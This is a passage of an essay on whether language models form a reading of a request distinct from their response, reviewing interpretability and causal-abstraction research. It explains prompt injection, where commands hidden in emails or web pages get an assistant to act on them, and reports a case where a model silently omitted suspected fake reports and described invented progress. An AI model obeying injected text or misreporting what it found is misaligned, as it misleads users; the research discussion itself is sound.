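Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between producing harmful answers and refusing to produce them. They could weaken either ability and leave the other intact. But both abilities are ways of responding to a request, and a model may understand the request equally well whichever one is weakened. The dissociation therefore doesn't show whether understanding is separate from either.

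Recognising harm is closer to understanding a request than to choosing a response, although it is a judgement about the request and doesn't establish what the user wants. The main results show half of a double dissociation, in which a model becomes worse at producing harmful answers but can mostly still recognise harm. The other half would be a model that can no longer recognise harm but can still produce harmful answers. This should be possible if the two abilities are separate, since a model can answer a request without recognising that it is dangerous.

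In an appendix, the researchers describe trying to remove recognition alone. They couldn't do this in Llama. As they removed more weights, the model's judgements of harm, its answers to trivia questions and the coherence of its text all got worse together. In Qwen2.5-14B, they report that they could remove recognition and leave other abilities largely intact, which would complete the double dissociation in one model.

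I doubt that the altered Qwen model had lost its ability to recognise harm. It seems more likely that it had acquired a strong tendency to say "no". Asked whether requests were harmful, it answered "no" to 99% of the harmful ones and 100% of the harmless ones, which either change could explain. But it still refused 81% of harmful requests when asked to carry them out. It also scored 4.5 out of 5 for explaining why requests were harmful, although the instructions for that test told it that they were.

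Refusal and recognition weren't fully separate in Qwen either. When Orgad and colleagues weakened refusal, the share of harmful requests that the model judged harmful fell from 99% to 63% with one method and 18% with another. Some of its explanations also became strange. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software on the grounds that "pirate software" was ambiguous. The weights that the researchers identified for the different abilities hardly overlapped, but that did not guarantee that the abilities were independent.

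### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Lesions and steering show that changing something in a network has an effect, but they don't establish how to describe what was changed. *Causal abstraction* is a more demanding test. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might describe the network, such as "work out how many blankets the user wants, then add 35", and maps the network's states to the algorithm's steps.

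The test swaps parts of the network's state between two runs. If the map assigns the requested number to some part, the researcher copies that part from a run with an order for twenty blankets into a run with an order for fifteen. The network should then do what the algorithm does when its number changes from 15 to 20. The share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

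Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak conditions, such a map can perfectly align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of the hidden states.

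This is roughly because the map can act as an enormous lookup table. Each input produces a distinct hidden state, so the map can match each state to its input and to the values the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can look up a hidden state that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. This works even if the network doesn't follow the algorithm's steps, as long as it keeps the inputs distinct and can produce the outputs.

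Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to" with the right name. With sufficiently flexible maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so this accuracy can't show that they were carrying out the algorithm.

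This affects both sides of the argument about reading and response. Take a network that always delivers 35 blankets too many. One description says that its middle layer holds the number requested, and later layers add 35. Another says that the middle layer already holds the number to deliver, and later layers only pass it on:

| | Order for 15 | After swapping in the state from an order for 20 |
|---|---|---|
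| State as a reading | Reads 15, delivers 50 | Reads 20, delivers 55 |
| State as an instruction | "Deliver 50", delivers 50 | "Deliver 55", delivers 55 |

Both descriptions predict every delivery and every swap correctly. Showing that an algorithm fits the network therefore can't establish either a separate reading, if the algorithm has two stages, or the dissolution argument, if it has one. With an unrestricted map, both algorithms would fit even if the network worked in some third way.

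### What restrictions can and cannot do

A match is evidence when the map could have failed to produce it. Most research on causal abstraction allows only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of hidden states but can't act as lookup tables. Steering is similarly restricted, because the experimenter adds the same vector for every request. Zhao and colleagues found that one such vector affected both refusals and judgements of harm. A flexible map would have given them much more freedom to obtain that result.

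Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks represent some things in ways that linear maps can't capture, so restricting ourselves to linear maps could make us miss a reading that exists. But if we relax the restriction, we lose our protection against finding readings everywhere. They call this a dilemma, and know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They also found that simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score as training progressed, so the complexity of the map needed for a good match may be more informative than the match itself.

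A simple map doesn't guarantee that the description is right either. In the blanket example, adding 35 to each number turns one description into the other, so a rule against complicated maps would hardly exclude either. A second use of the state would help more, as it did for the machine with two memory cells. If the network can also report how many blankets the user wanted, the second description needs an extra step in which the network subtracts 35 before answering.

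In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction as a way to explain what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. They argue that questions about computation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. On this approach, an algorithm should fit the swaps we have already made and also predict what will happen with new requests and new interventions.

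I think this is a good reply to the claim that all descriptions are equally good. A lookup table built from a hundred orders for blankets can't predict the next order, whereas "works out the number and adds 35" can. But restrictions on the map are still needed, because a flexible map can learn a task from examples and then predict new cases correctly with little help from the network. It would therefore be sensible to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network as well. If it predicts new cases equally well there, its accuracy comes from the map itself.

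### Bad players who want to win

Considering only behaviour and choosing the simplest explanation of it may not avoid these problems. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) showed that this approach fails for the related problem of working out what people want from what they do, given that people don't always act in their own interests.

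A chess player who keeps losing may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants as a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes, and the way the person pursues it as a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. If π is the person's complete behaviour, including what he would do in situations that never arise, then

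*p*(*R*) = π

Behaviour determines only the result of this equation. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the same behaviour. Watching the player for longer doesn't help, because π already includes everything he would ever do.

Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't help either, because some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the player is perfectly rational and wants only to make exactly the moves he makes. In another, he wants nothing, and his planner produces those moves regardless. A third reverses both parts of a sensible explanation, so that he wants the opposite of what we thought and fails at it to the same degree that we thought he succeeded.

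To compare their simplicity, let *K* be the length of the shortest computer program that specifies something. Any pair that yields the behaviour can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first two absurd pairs consist of little more than a description of the behaviour. So, for some fixed number *c*,

*K*(absurd pair) ≤ *K*(π) + *c* ≤ *K*(any pair that fits) + 2*c*

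The true explanation can therefore be at most a small, fixed amount simpler than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex, since it has to specify both what the player wants and how he falls short. They conclude that we need assumptions about people in addition to observations of their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

### From goals to readings

The argument also applies to a network if we replace the goal with a reading. Let *f*(*x*) be everything the network does with request *x*, let *r*(*x*) be the network's reading of *x*, and let *p* be a response policy such that *p*(*r*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). If *r* gives every request a different reading, such a policy exists, however odd the readings are.

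The absurd pairs have counterparts too. We could say that the network's reading is just the text of the request and that its policy does all the processing. Or we could say that its reading is already the response and its policy does nothing, which is the conclusion of the dissolution argument. We could also say that the two-button network reads "open" as "close" and "close" as "open", and then always does the opposite of what it has read.

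Answers to questions about the request don't solve the problem, because they are also part of *f*. Having to subtract 35 before reporting the number of blankets is awkward, but the rule "subtract 35 before using this number for anything but deliveries" is short and covers every other use. Simplicity is therefore only a slight reason to reject such a description.

As the two-button network showed, we can infer from behaviour which distinctions a reading has to preserve, but not what the reading represents them as. This gives little support to the dissolution argument, because the behaviour doesn't single out the one-stage description either.

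The result is less limiting for networks than for people, because it concerns only behaviour and we can also look inside a network. Two networks that behave identically can still react differently when we alter their hidden states, and under a restricted map those reactions can favour one description over another. We also know more about what requests mean than about what a stranger wants. "Open the door" has a public meaning, and a language model learned the word "open" from texts in which people mostly used it for opening things. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the model doesn't take "open" to mean "close" and then do the opposite of what it understood. But this is still an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need, because we could not have inferred it from the model's behaviour.

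## Locating understanding in what stays fixed when the response changes

The soldier ordered to burn a bridge could use the same understanding of the order to obey it, refuse it, report it or pretend to obey it. According to the remaining reply to the dissolution argument, a network likewise has a reading of a request if the same understanding would support complying, refusing, paraphrasing, translating or doing the opposite, depending on the network's goals and circumstances. Such a reading has *counterfactual robustness*.

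The test is counterfactual because a network gives only one response at a time. Experimenters keep the request the same, change whatever lies behind the response, and check whether the state remains. To find the state's causal role, they would instead change the state and see which responses follow.

To count as a network's interpretation of a request, a state has to stay fixed while the response changes, and each of the different responses has to depend on it. Staying fixed is not enough, because the wording of the request also stays the same however the network responds, and the wording is not an interpretation.

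### Changing the context, the training or the task

Suppose only managers at a company may delete files, and a user tells an assistant to delete the drafts in a folder. The assistant should comply if the user is a manager and decline if he is a trainee, but it should interpret the request the same way in both cases. If the text mentions the user's job after the request, the hidden states of the request's tokens must be identical, so comparing them is uninformative. If the job comes first, the states can differ. Some differences would be harmless, since the states may only record who is asking, and some would be correct, since context can change which files "the drafts" refers to. An informative experiment would therefore put context that is irrelevant to the request's meaning first and check whether later steps still use the same record of what the user wants.

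Retraining can change every weight, so the same information can end up along a different direction, as the harm signal did in Gemma 3. Checking whether the retrained network still makes the same distinctions between requests, and still uses them, is therefore more useful than checking whether its vectors have stayed the same. The harmfulness signal in Zhao and colleagues' models survived fine-tuning, which meets the first of these two criteria.

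An experimenter can also keep the context and weights fixed but give the network a different task, such as translating the request or saying what would count as fulfilling it. This is usually the most demanding change because different tasks need different information. An assistant can decline every request to delete something just by detecting the word "delete", but to translate a request to delete the drafts and keep the final version, it has to distinguish the drafts from the final version.

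### A second use for the four requests

The two-button network received one of four requests and pressed left for "open" or right for "close", which took only 1 bit. Now give it a camera as well, which it has to point at the object that the request mentions:

| Request | Button | Camera | Smallest state adequate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Left | Door | 00 |
| Open the window | Left | Window | 01 |
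| Close the door | Right | Door | 10 |
| Close the window | Right | Window | 11 |

The button requires the network to separate the requests by action, and the camera requires it to separate them by object. A state that serves both must distinguish all four requests, which takes 2 bits.

The same reasoning works for any set of uses. Let *r*ₜ(*x*) be the correct response to request *x* in use *t*. Each use groups requests *x* and *x*′ together when *r*ₜ(*x*) = *r*ₜ(*x*′). The *common refinement* of these groupings puts two requests together exactly when every use does. The smallest state adequate for all the uses has one value for each group in the common refinement, since that value determines the correct response in every use. If there were fewer values, two requests from different groups would share one, and the network would respond incorrectly to at least one of them in some use.

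Giving a network more ways to respond to a request doesn't always require it to keep more information about the request. If it complies by pressing left for "open" and right for "close", it can do the opposite of what the user wants by swapping the buttons, which still only requires distinguishing "open" from "close". Refusing every request in the same words requires no information about which request was made. So a network that can obey, disobey and refuse might still keep no record of whether the user mentioned the door or the window, while a network that can only paraphrase has to keep that as well as whether the user said "open" or "close".

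The rule also assumes that the network forms its state before it receives any signal of which use is coming. If a "camera" signal arrives before the request, the network can keep the object and drop the action. On another occasion it can keep the action and drop the object, so it never needs more than 1 bit at a time.

The rule also doesn't specify how the network stores what it keeps. In the table, only the button uses the first digit of the state and only the camera uses the second. A supporter of the dissolution argument could call these two separate instructions, "press left" and "point at the door", stored together. Adding paraphrasing as a third use helps, because a paraphrase depends on both digits. But the network might then store 1 bit for the button, 1 for the camera and another 2 for the paraphrase. It would respond correctly in all three uses with 4 bits and no shared grasp of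 the request. An experimenter could detect this by changing "open" to "close" in one of the stored records and checking whether the other responses changed too.

### Finding out about a door from a robot's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more ambitious version of the idea that a wide range of uses forces a system to hold information. In *General agents contain world models*, they showed that any agent competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, which can be recovered from its choices alone.

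In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state in full and follows a fixed policy, which takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of every *P*, with an error of at most

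√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and within about 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. The agent therefore needs an accurate model to achieve long goals, even if it fails at them fairly often.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two mutually exclusive goals. For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticking door 50 times, and each push has an unknown probability of opening it. We let the robot choose between "it opens at least *k* times" and "it opens fewer than *k* times". If the true probability is 0.7, a perfectly competent robot prefers the first option up to *k* = 35 and the second from *k* = 36 onwards. The switching point, 35 out of 50, reveals the probability.

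This is the common-refinement rule applied to doors. Each value of *k* sorts all possible doors into two groups, those where the robot should choose the first option and those where it should choose the second. Together, the 50 values sort the doors into 51 groups, and a robot that always chooses well has to behave differently for each group.

The kind of goal also matters, because having many goals is not enough if none of them depends on the information. Richens and colleagues also showed that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

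They tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents competent at fewer goals.

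The theorem shows that the robot must have learned about doors, because the door stays fixed as the robot's goals vary. It shows little about how the robot understands requests. The request here is the goal itself, which the experimenter supplies in a formal language with exact conditions for success, and the assumption of competence already excludes an agent that often mistakes one goal for another. A competent agent does have to distinguish goals that call for different actions, but that already follows from the simpler rule about groupings.

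The theorem also doesn't locate the model in any particular state. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A supporter of the dissolution argument can accept the whole result and reply that there is still only a policy. But the result undermines the idea that a system shaped by its responses can encode only responses. Someone who knows the robot's goals and choices can learn facts about the door that the robot was never asked to report.

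Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which seems to rule out this kind of inference from behaviour, doesn't apply here because Richens and colleagues assume that they know what the agent is trying to do and that it usually succeeds. A similar theorem about how a network interprets requests would need a similar assumption, for instance that the network usually takes requests to mean what they mean in public.

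### Learning to answer without seeing a question

Some of the best evidence from changes in training is now historical. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models in ways that should not have taught them to follow instructions. In one experiment, they removed the instructions from 1,030 instruction-answer pairs and trained a model on the answers alone. They then gave it new instructions and used an automatic judge to compare its answers with those of a model trained on the full pairs. A score of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

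These were the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, along with those of other experiments in which the training data covered only one narrow task:

| Change to the base model | Wins against the ordinary instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on answers without instructions | 43.3% |
| Training on school maths problems | 23.7% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on short programs | 16.9% |
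| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| No training, three rules applied to its output | 24.4% |

The model trained on answers alone saw no instructions, so it cannot have learned from those answers which one goes with which instruction. Answers sometimes begin by repeating the question, but removing most of these repetitions made almost no difference in a test on another model, OLMo. The models trained only on poems still wrote recipes or biographies when asked. The exception was training on chess, which brought no improvement over the base model.

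The method in the last row of the table leaves the network unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition, and alter the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should". They multiplied the network's output probabilities by those from the rules. For any given text, the hidden states were therefore the same as in the base model. The combined system still followed instructions far more often, so the same states could support both continuing a text and answering it.

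This fits the view that a base model already interprets requests and that instruction tuning mostly changes what it does with those interpretations. Hewitt and colleagues instead suggest that pretraining may produce a mapping from instructions to responses, which further training only reveals. If so, the base model had already learned a response policy from texts in which people did as others asked, and the experiment uncovered this hidden policy rather than a separate interpretation of the request.

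Their other evidence doesn't settle which description is right. They compared the probability a model assigned to the correct answer to an instruction with the probability it assigned to the answer to a different, random instruction. The Llama base model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. But a system that had noticed only the topic of a request for a tiramisu recipe would still rate the recipe as more likely than tax advice. Comparing the recipe with a history of tiramisu would be a harder test, since both share the topic but only the recipe complies. All the experiments also measured whether models complied, so they don't show that the same states would have supported a translation or an informed refusal.

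Llama 2 may also have seen instructions and answers during pretraining. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any in its pretraining data, but training OLMo on answers alone had much the same effect, raising its score from 4.7% to 43.7%.

### One swap, several answers

To show that several responses share a state, an experimenter has to change that state and observe what happens to each response. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came close to doing this with models from the AI company Anthropic, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed the Jacobian lens, a technique that assigns a vector to every token in a model's vocabulary. To find the vector for "France" at a given layer, they measured how small changes to the hidden states there affected the model's tendency to produce "France", immediately or later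 in the text, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts.

They then gave the model several sentences about France to complete, such as ones about its capital, language and continent. In each case, they swapped the amounts of the "France" and "China" vectors in the hidden states and changed nothing else. The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. When they repeated this with other countries and with months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, and 101 did when they doubled the strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original vector was only weakly present.

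The vectors that the lens finds also affect answers that don't contain the corresponding word, so they are more like something the model can draw on than instructions to say one word. This is a reply to supporters of the dissolution argument, who could object that the lens finds tendencies to say a word, and that a tendency to say "China" is the beginning of a response. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the "spider" vector was active although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, the researchers added the "lightning" vector to the user's message and later asked whether the model had noticed an implanted thought. The model reported lightning at that point but didn't mention it earlier in its answer.

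The concepts in these experiments were also parts of a sentence rather than what someone was asking for. To test a request directly, the researchers could use the same method to swap "door" for "window" in a request to open the door. They could then check whether the model opens the window when it complies, declines to open the window when it refuses, and mentions a window when it translates the request.

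Other experiments show how far one state falls short of serving every use. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question that went with it:

| Task | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continued in Spanish |
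| Say whether the passage switches language partway through | Still detected an inserted French sentence |

The results were similar for all eight passages. The model evidently continued the text using another record of the language, which the swap did not change. So this partly fits the case where a network keeps separate records for separate uses, except that one record serves several related uses. The model uses the swapped record to answer questions about the passage, but not to continue the text.

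Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the components of hidden states that can be built from a few lens vectors, and describe it as a kind of shared workspace. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that much of what a language model does happens without it. When the researchers suppressed the strongest lens vectors, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and pick out the answer to a question from a passage, but it became much worse at translation and at questions that took two steps of reasoning. Some understanding of text must therefore happen outside the workspace, or at least without the vectors they suppressed.

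### What the model prepares while it reads

The contents of the workspace also depend on the model's task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage, preceded by one of two questions. When the model only had to supply the next word, which had to be an adjective, it supplied one, but the "adjective" vector was not among the strongest at any point in the passage. When the model had to say which part of speech came next, that vector appeared while it was reading. The model had the information in both cases, since it chose an adjective in the first, but only the second task put that information into a form the model could report.

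Line length gave a similar result. The model could break lines of text at roughly the right place without any number appearing in the workspace, and swapping numbers there didn't affect where the lines broke. When the model had to say how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the workspace and swapping them changed its answer.

We would expect this of a system that has advance information about which use is coming, and it makes a single fixed reading less plausible. A defender of the reply could say that the underlying information stayed the same and only its availability changed. These results are compatible with that, but the "same grasp" is then information that the network can put into different forms, rather than a single state used for every response.

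Alignment training also affects what a model represents while it processes a message. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its alignment-trained version a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and whose pain had gone. Partway through the message, before any request, the trained model's strongest vectors included "safe" if the dose was 1,000 milligrams and "dangerous" if it was 8,000. The base model's were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The researchers suggest that a trained model no longer has to predict the user's next word, which leaves room in those states for preparing its own answer.

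Some of what a chat model represents at the tokens of a request therefore comes from how developers trained it to respond. But "dangerous" is an appraisal, like the locksmith's suspicion, and a model can add an appraisal without losing track of what the user took. The experiment shows only that the lens detected no such appraisal in the base model at that point. The base model may still have registered the dose.

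### When the text to translate is itself a request

Suppose a user asks a model to translate "Write a poem about the sea" into French, and the model writes a poem about the sea instead. Attackers exploit this kind of mistake in prompt injection, where they hide commands in emails or web pages, hoping that an assistant will act on text it should only process.

Such a mistake is weaker evidence against a robust reading than it first appears. The sentence seems to lead straight to its execution even when the user wants something else done with it, which would make it resemble the hen's food call. But the model must have understood what the embedded sentence asks for, or it could not have written a suitable poem. It was wrong about whether anyone was asking it to write one. By the definition at the start, recognising who is giving directions is part of reading a request, so the model may have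 misread the user's whole message even though it understood each sentence in it.

Another possibility is that the model recognised the sentence as something to translate, but its tendency to write poems on demand was too strong. Both faults produce the same poem, so an experimenter trying to tell them apart could ask the model which sentence is the user's instruction and look for an internal state that distinguishes text to obey from text to process. If that state was correct when the model wrote the poem, the fault lay in how it chose its response.

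A model that always obeyed commands instead of translating them would fail the test of counterfactual robustness for those two tasks. A model that usually translates commands but sometimes obeys them passes the test at least when it translates. Its mistakes show that it sometimes selects the wrong response, which doesn't imply that only one response was available.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a case in which a model's recognition differed from its response. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about AI research and received fabricated reports that Anthropic had disbanded a research team. While it processed them, vectors for "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were among the strongest. Claude left the reports out of its answer without mentioning that anything was wrong, and described some invented progress instead. The researchers didn't alter those vectors in this case, so we can't be sure that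 they caused the omission.

### Knowing what a rhyme is and not writing one

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models that can define a concept often fail to apply it, which suggests that the same understanding doesn't support every use of the concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

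Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition and every example wrong in the same way. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it can answer the well-chosen questions correctly and still fail elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

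They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They also got about 27% of judgements about whether an example fits the concept wrong, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. The most recent models date from around the beginning of 2025, so these rates are probably out of date for the best models of 2026, although newer models could still show the same pattern.

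The poem is weaker evidence against the distinction between reading and response than it seems. Under the definition based on compliance, GPT-4o understood the request for an ABAB poem fairly well, since it could describe what would count as complying and recognize that the words it had chosen did not rhyme. It still failed to comply, as a person might who understands a request to juggle but drops the balls. The failure is strange because finding a word that rhymes with "out" should be no harder for GPT-4o than explaining the rhyme scheme. GPT-4o could use its knowledge of rhyme to explain the scheme and check the poem, but for some reason that knowledge had too little influence on its writing.

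The mistaken judgements are a bigger problem. Being able to tell which examples fit a request is close to what it means to understand it, so a model that defines slant rhyme correctly but misclassifies many pairs of words has an incomplete understanding. The definition and the judgement may depend on different states, or on a single state that is good enough for only one of them.

### Several mechanisms for one answer

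In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that such cases call for a different conception of understanding. In people, the abilities to do something, explain it and spot mistakes in it usually go together, so we attribute them all to a single underlying understanding. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this assumption is unreliable for language models, in which many partly independent mechanisms contribute to each answer. They call these models polyphonic, a term the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin used for Dostoevsky's novels because he thought they contained many independent voices.

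"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, the standard method taught in school. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the model used. The model seems to use different mechanisms to add and to explain addition.

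A model can also have several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same task. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone. The searches found several such sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable. A model may therefore still understand something when a mechanism that usually handles it is inactive. For the same reason, Claude may still have represented the passage's language when it continued in Spanish despite the swap.

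A model can also have a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer. The mechanism may be inactive, work from a wrong description of the case, or be overridden by less reliable ones, or the model may have too little computation to use it properly. In one experiment on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. In another experiment, a network that had learned to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis made impossible moves when forced to take detours. The first researchers to study it concluded that it had not learned the street map. Queloz and Beckmann, with a colleague, later recovered an accurate map from its internal states. The map stayed fixed when the route changed, and they traced the errors to the way the network kept track of its own position.

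Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its *hold*, which is how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does. GPT-4o's failed poem could be a case of weak hold, in which something overrode a good grasp of rhyme. They acknowledge that the model may instead have lacked the relevant mechanism for writing.

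This distinction is close to the one between reading and response, but the two differ in one kind of case. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism controls its output. A model that reads a request correctly but is then overridden by a bad habit does not meet that definition, whereas in this report's terms its reading is correct and its response is at fault. Their definition suits someone deciding whether to trust an answer better than a developer deciding which part of a model to repair.

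If this account of how language models work is right, the demand for "one and the same grasp" behind every response is too strong. It would be more realistic to say that a network has a reading of a request only relative to a range of uses. In Claude, the workspace would support a reading for naming, inferring and reporting, while other mechanisms would support fluent continuation. The sharing of a state across uses would then be a matter of degree, and its extent may differ between requests to the same model.

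### Whether the reply gives the argument away

According to the dissolution argument, a network has no reading of a request apart from its response policy. A critic could say that the reply to this argument leads to the same conclusion, because it identifies the state between request and response through complying, refusing, translating and paraphrasing, which are all responses. A reading would then be only a larger response policy that covers more tasks.

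A reading involves more than a pattern of responses, as the three uses of the four requests show. One network has a single 2-bit record that the button, the camera and the paraphrase all draw on. Another has three separate records totaling 4 bits. The two networks give the same responses to every request in every use, but they behave differently when an experimenter changes "open" to "close" in one record. In the first network the button and the paraphrase both change, and in the second only one of them does.

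They may also learn differently. Suppose a trainer uses only the button to teach both networks that "unseal" means "open". If the first network learns this by giving "unseal the door" the state it already has for "open the door", it will be able to paraphrase the new request without further training. The second network has no reason to, because the training has changed only the record for the button. Someone who knew just the networks' responses before the training could not have predicted this difference. So the description in terms of a shared reading does some explanatory work that a list of responses can't do. (The first network could also learn a special rule for the button, and the prediction would then fail.)

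The critic is right that this kind of reading has no content apart from all possible responses. Similarly, a banknote would be worthless if nobody ever accepted banknotes, but its value doesn't depend on whether its owner spends, saves or burns it. A reading can likewise depend on what a network would do across many tasks without depending on what it does this time, and premise 4 of the dissolution argument needed it to depend on what the network does this time. The reply does give up the idea of an act of understanding that is complete in itself and unconnected to anything a hearer might do, but Wittgenstein had already given reasons to abandon that idea.

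A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to choose the uses. If the only use is pressing buttons, the two-button network has no reading separate from its response. If the uses include repeating the request word for word, the common refinement separates "open the door" from "please open the door", and a reading can't be coarser than the text. Neither result is what we mean by understanding. We want those two requests to have the same reading, because the same actions comply with both, and we want "Shut the door!" and "Is the door shut?" to have different readings, because different actions comply with each.

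We choose those uses based on what requests mean among people, and we could not derive the choice from any measurement of the network. Once we have chosen, experiments can determine whether the network has a state that groups requests in this way and whether its different responses draw on that state.
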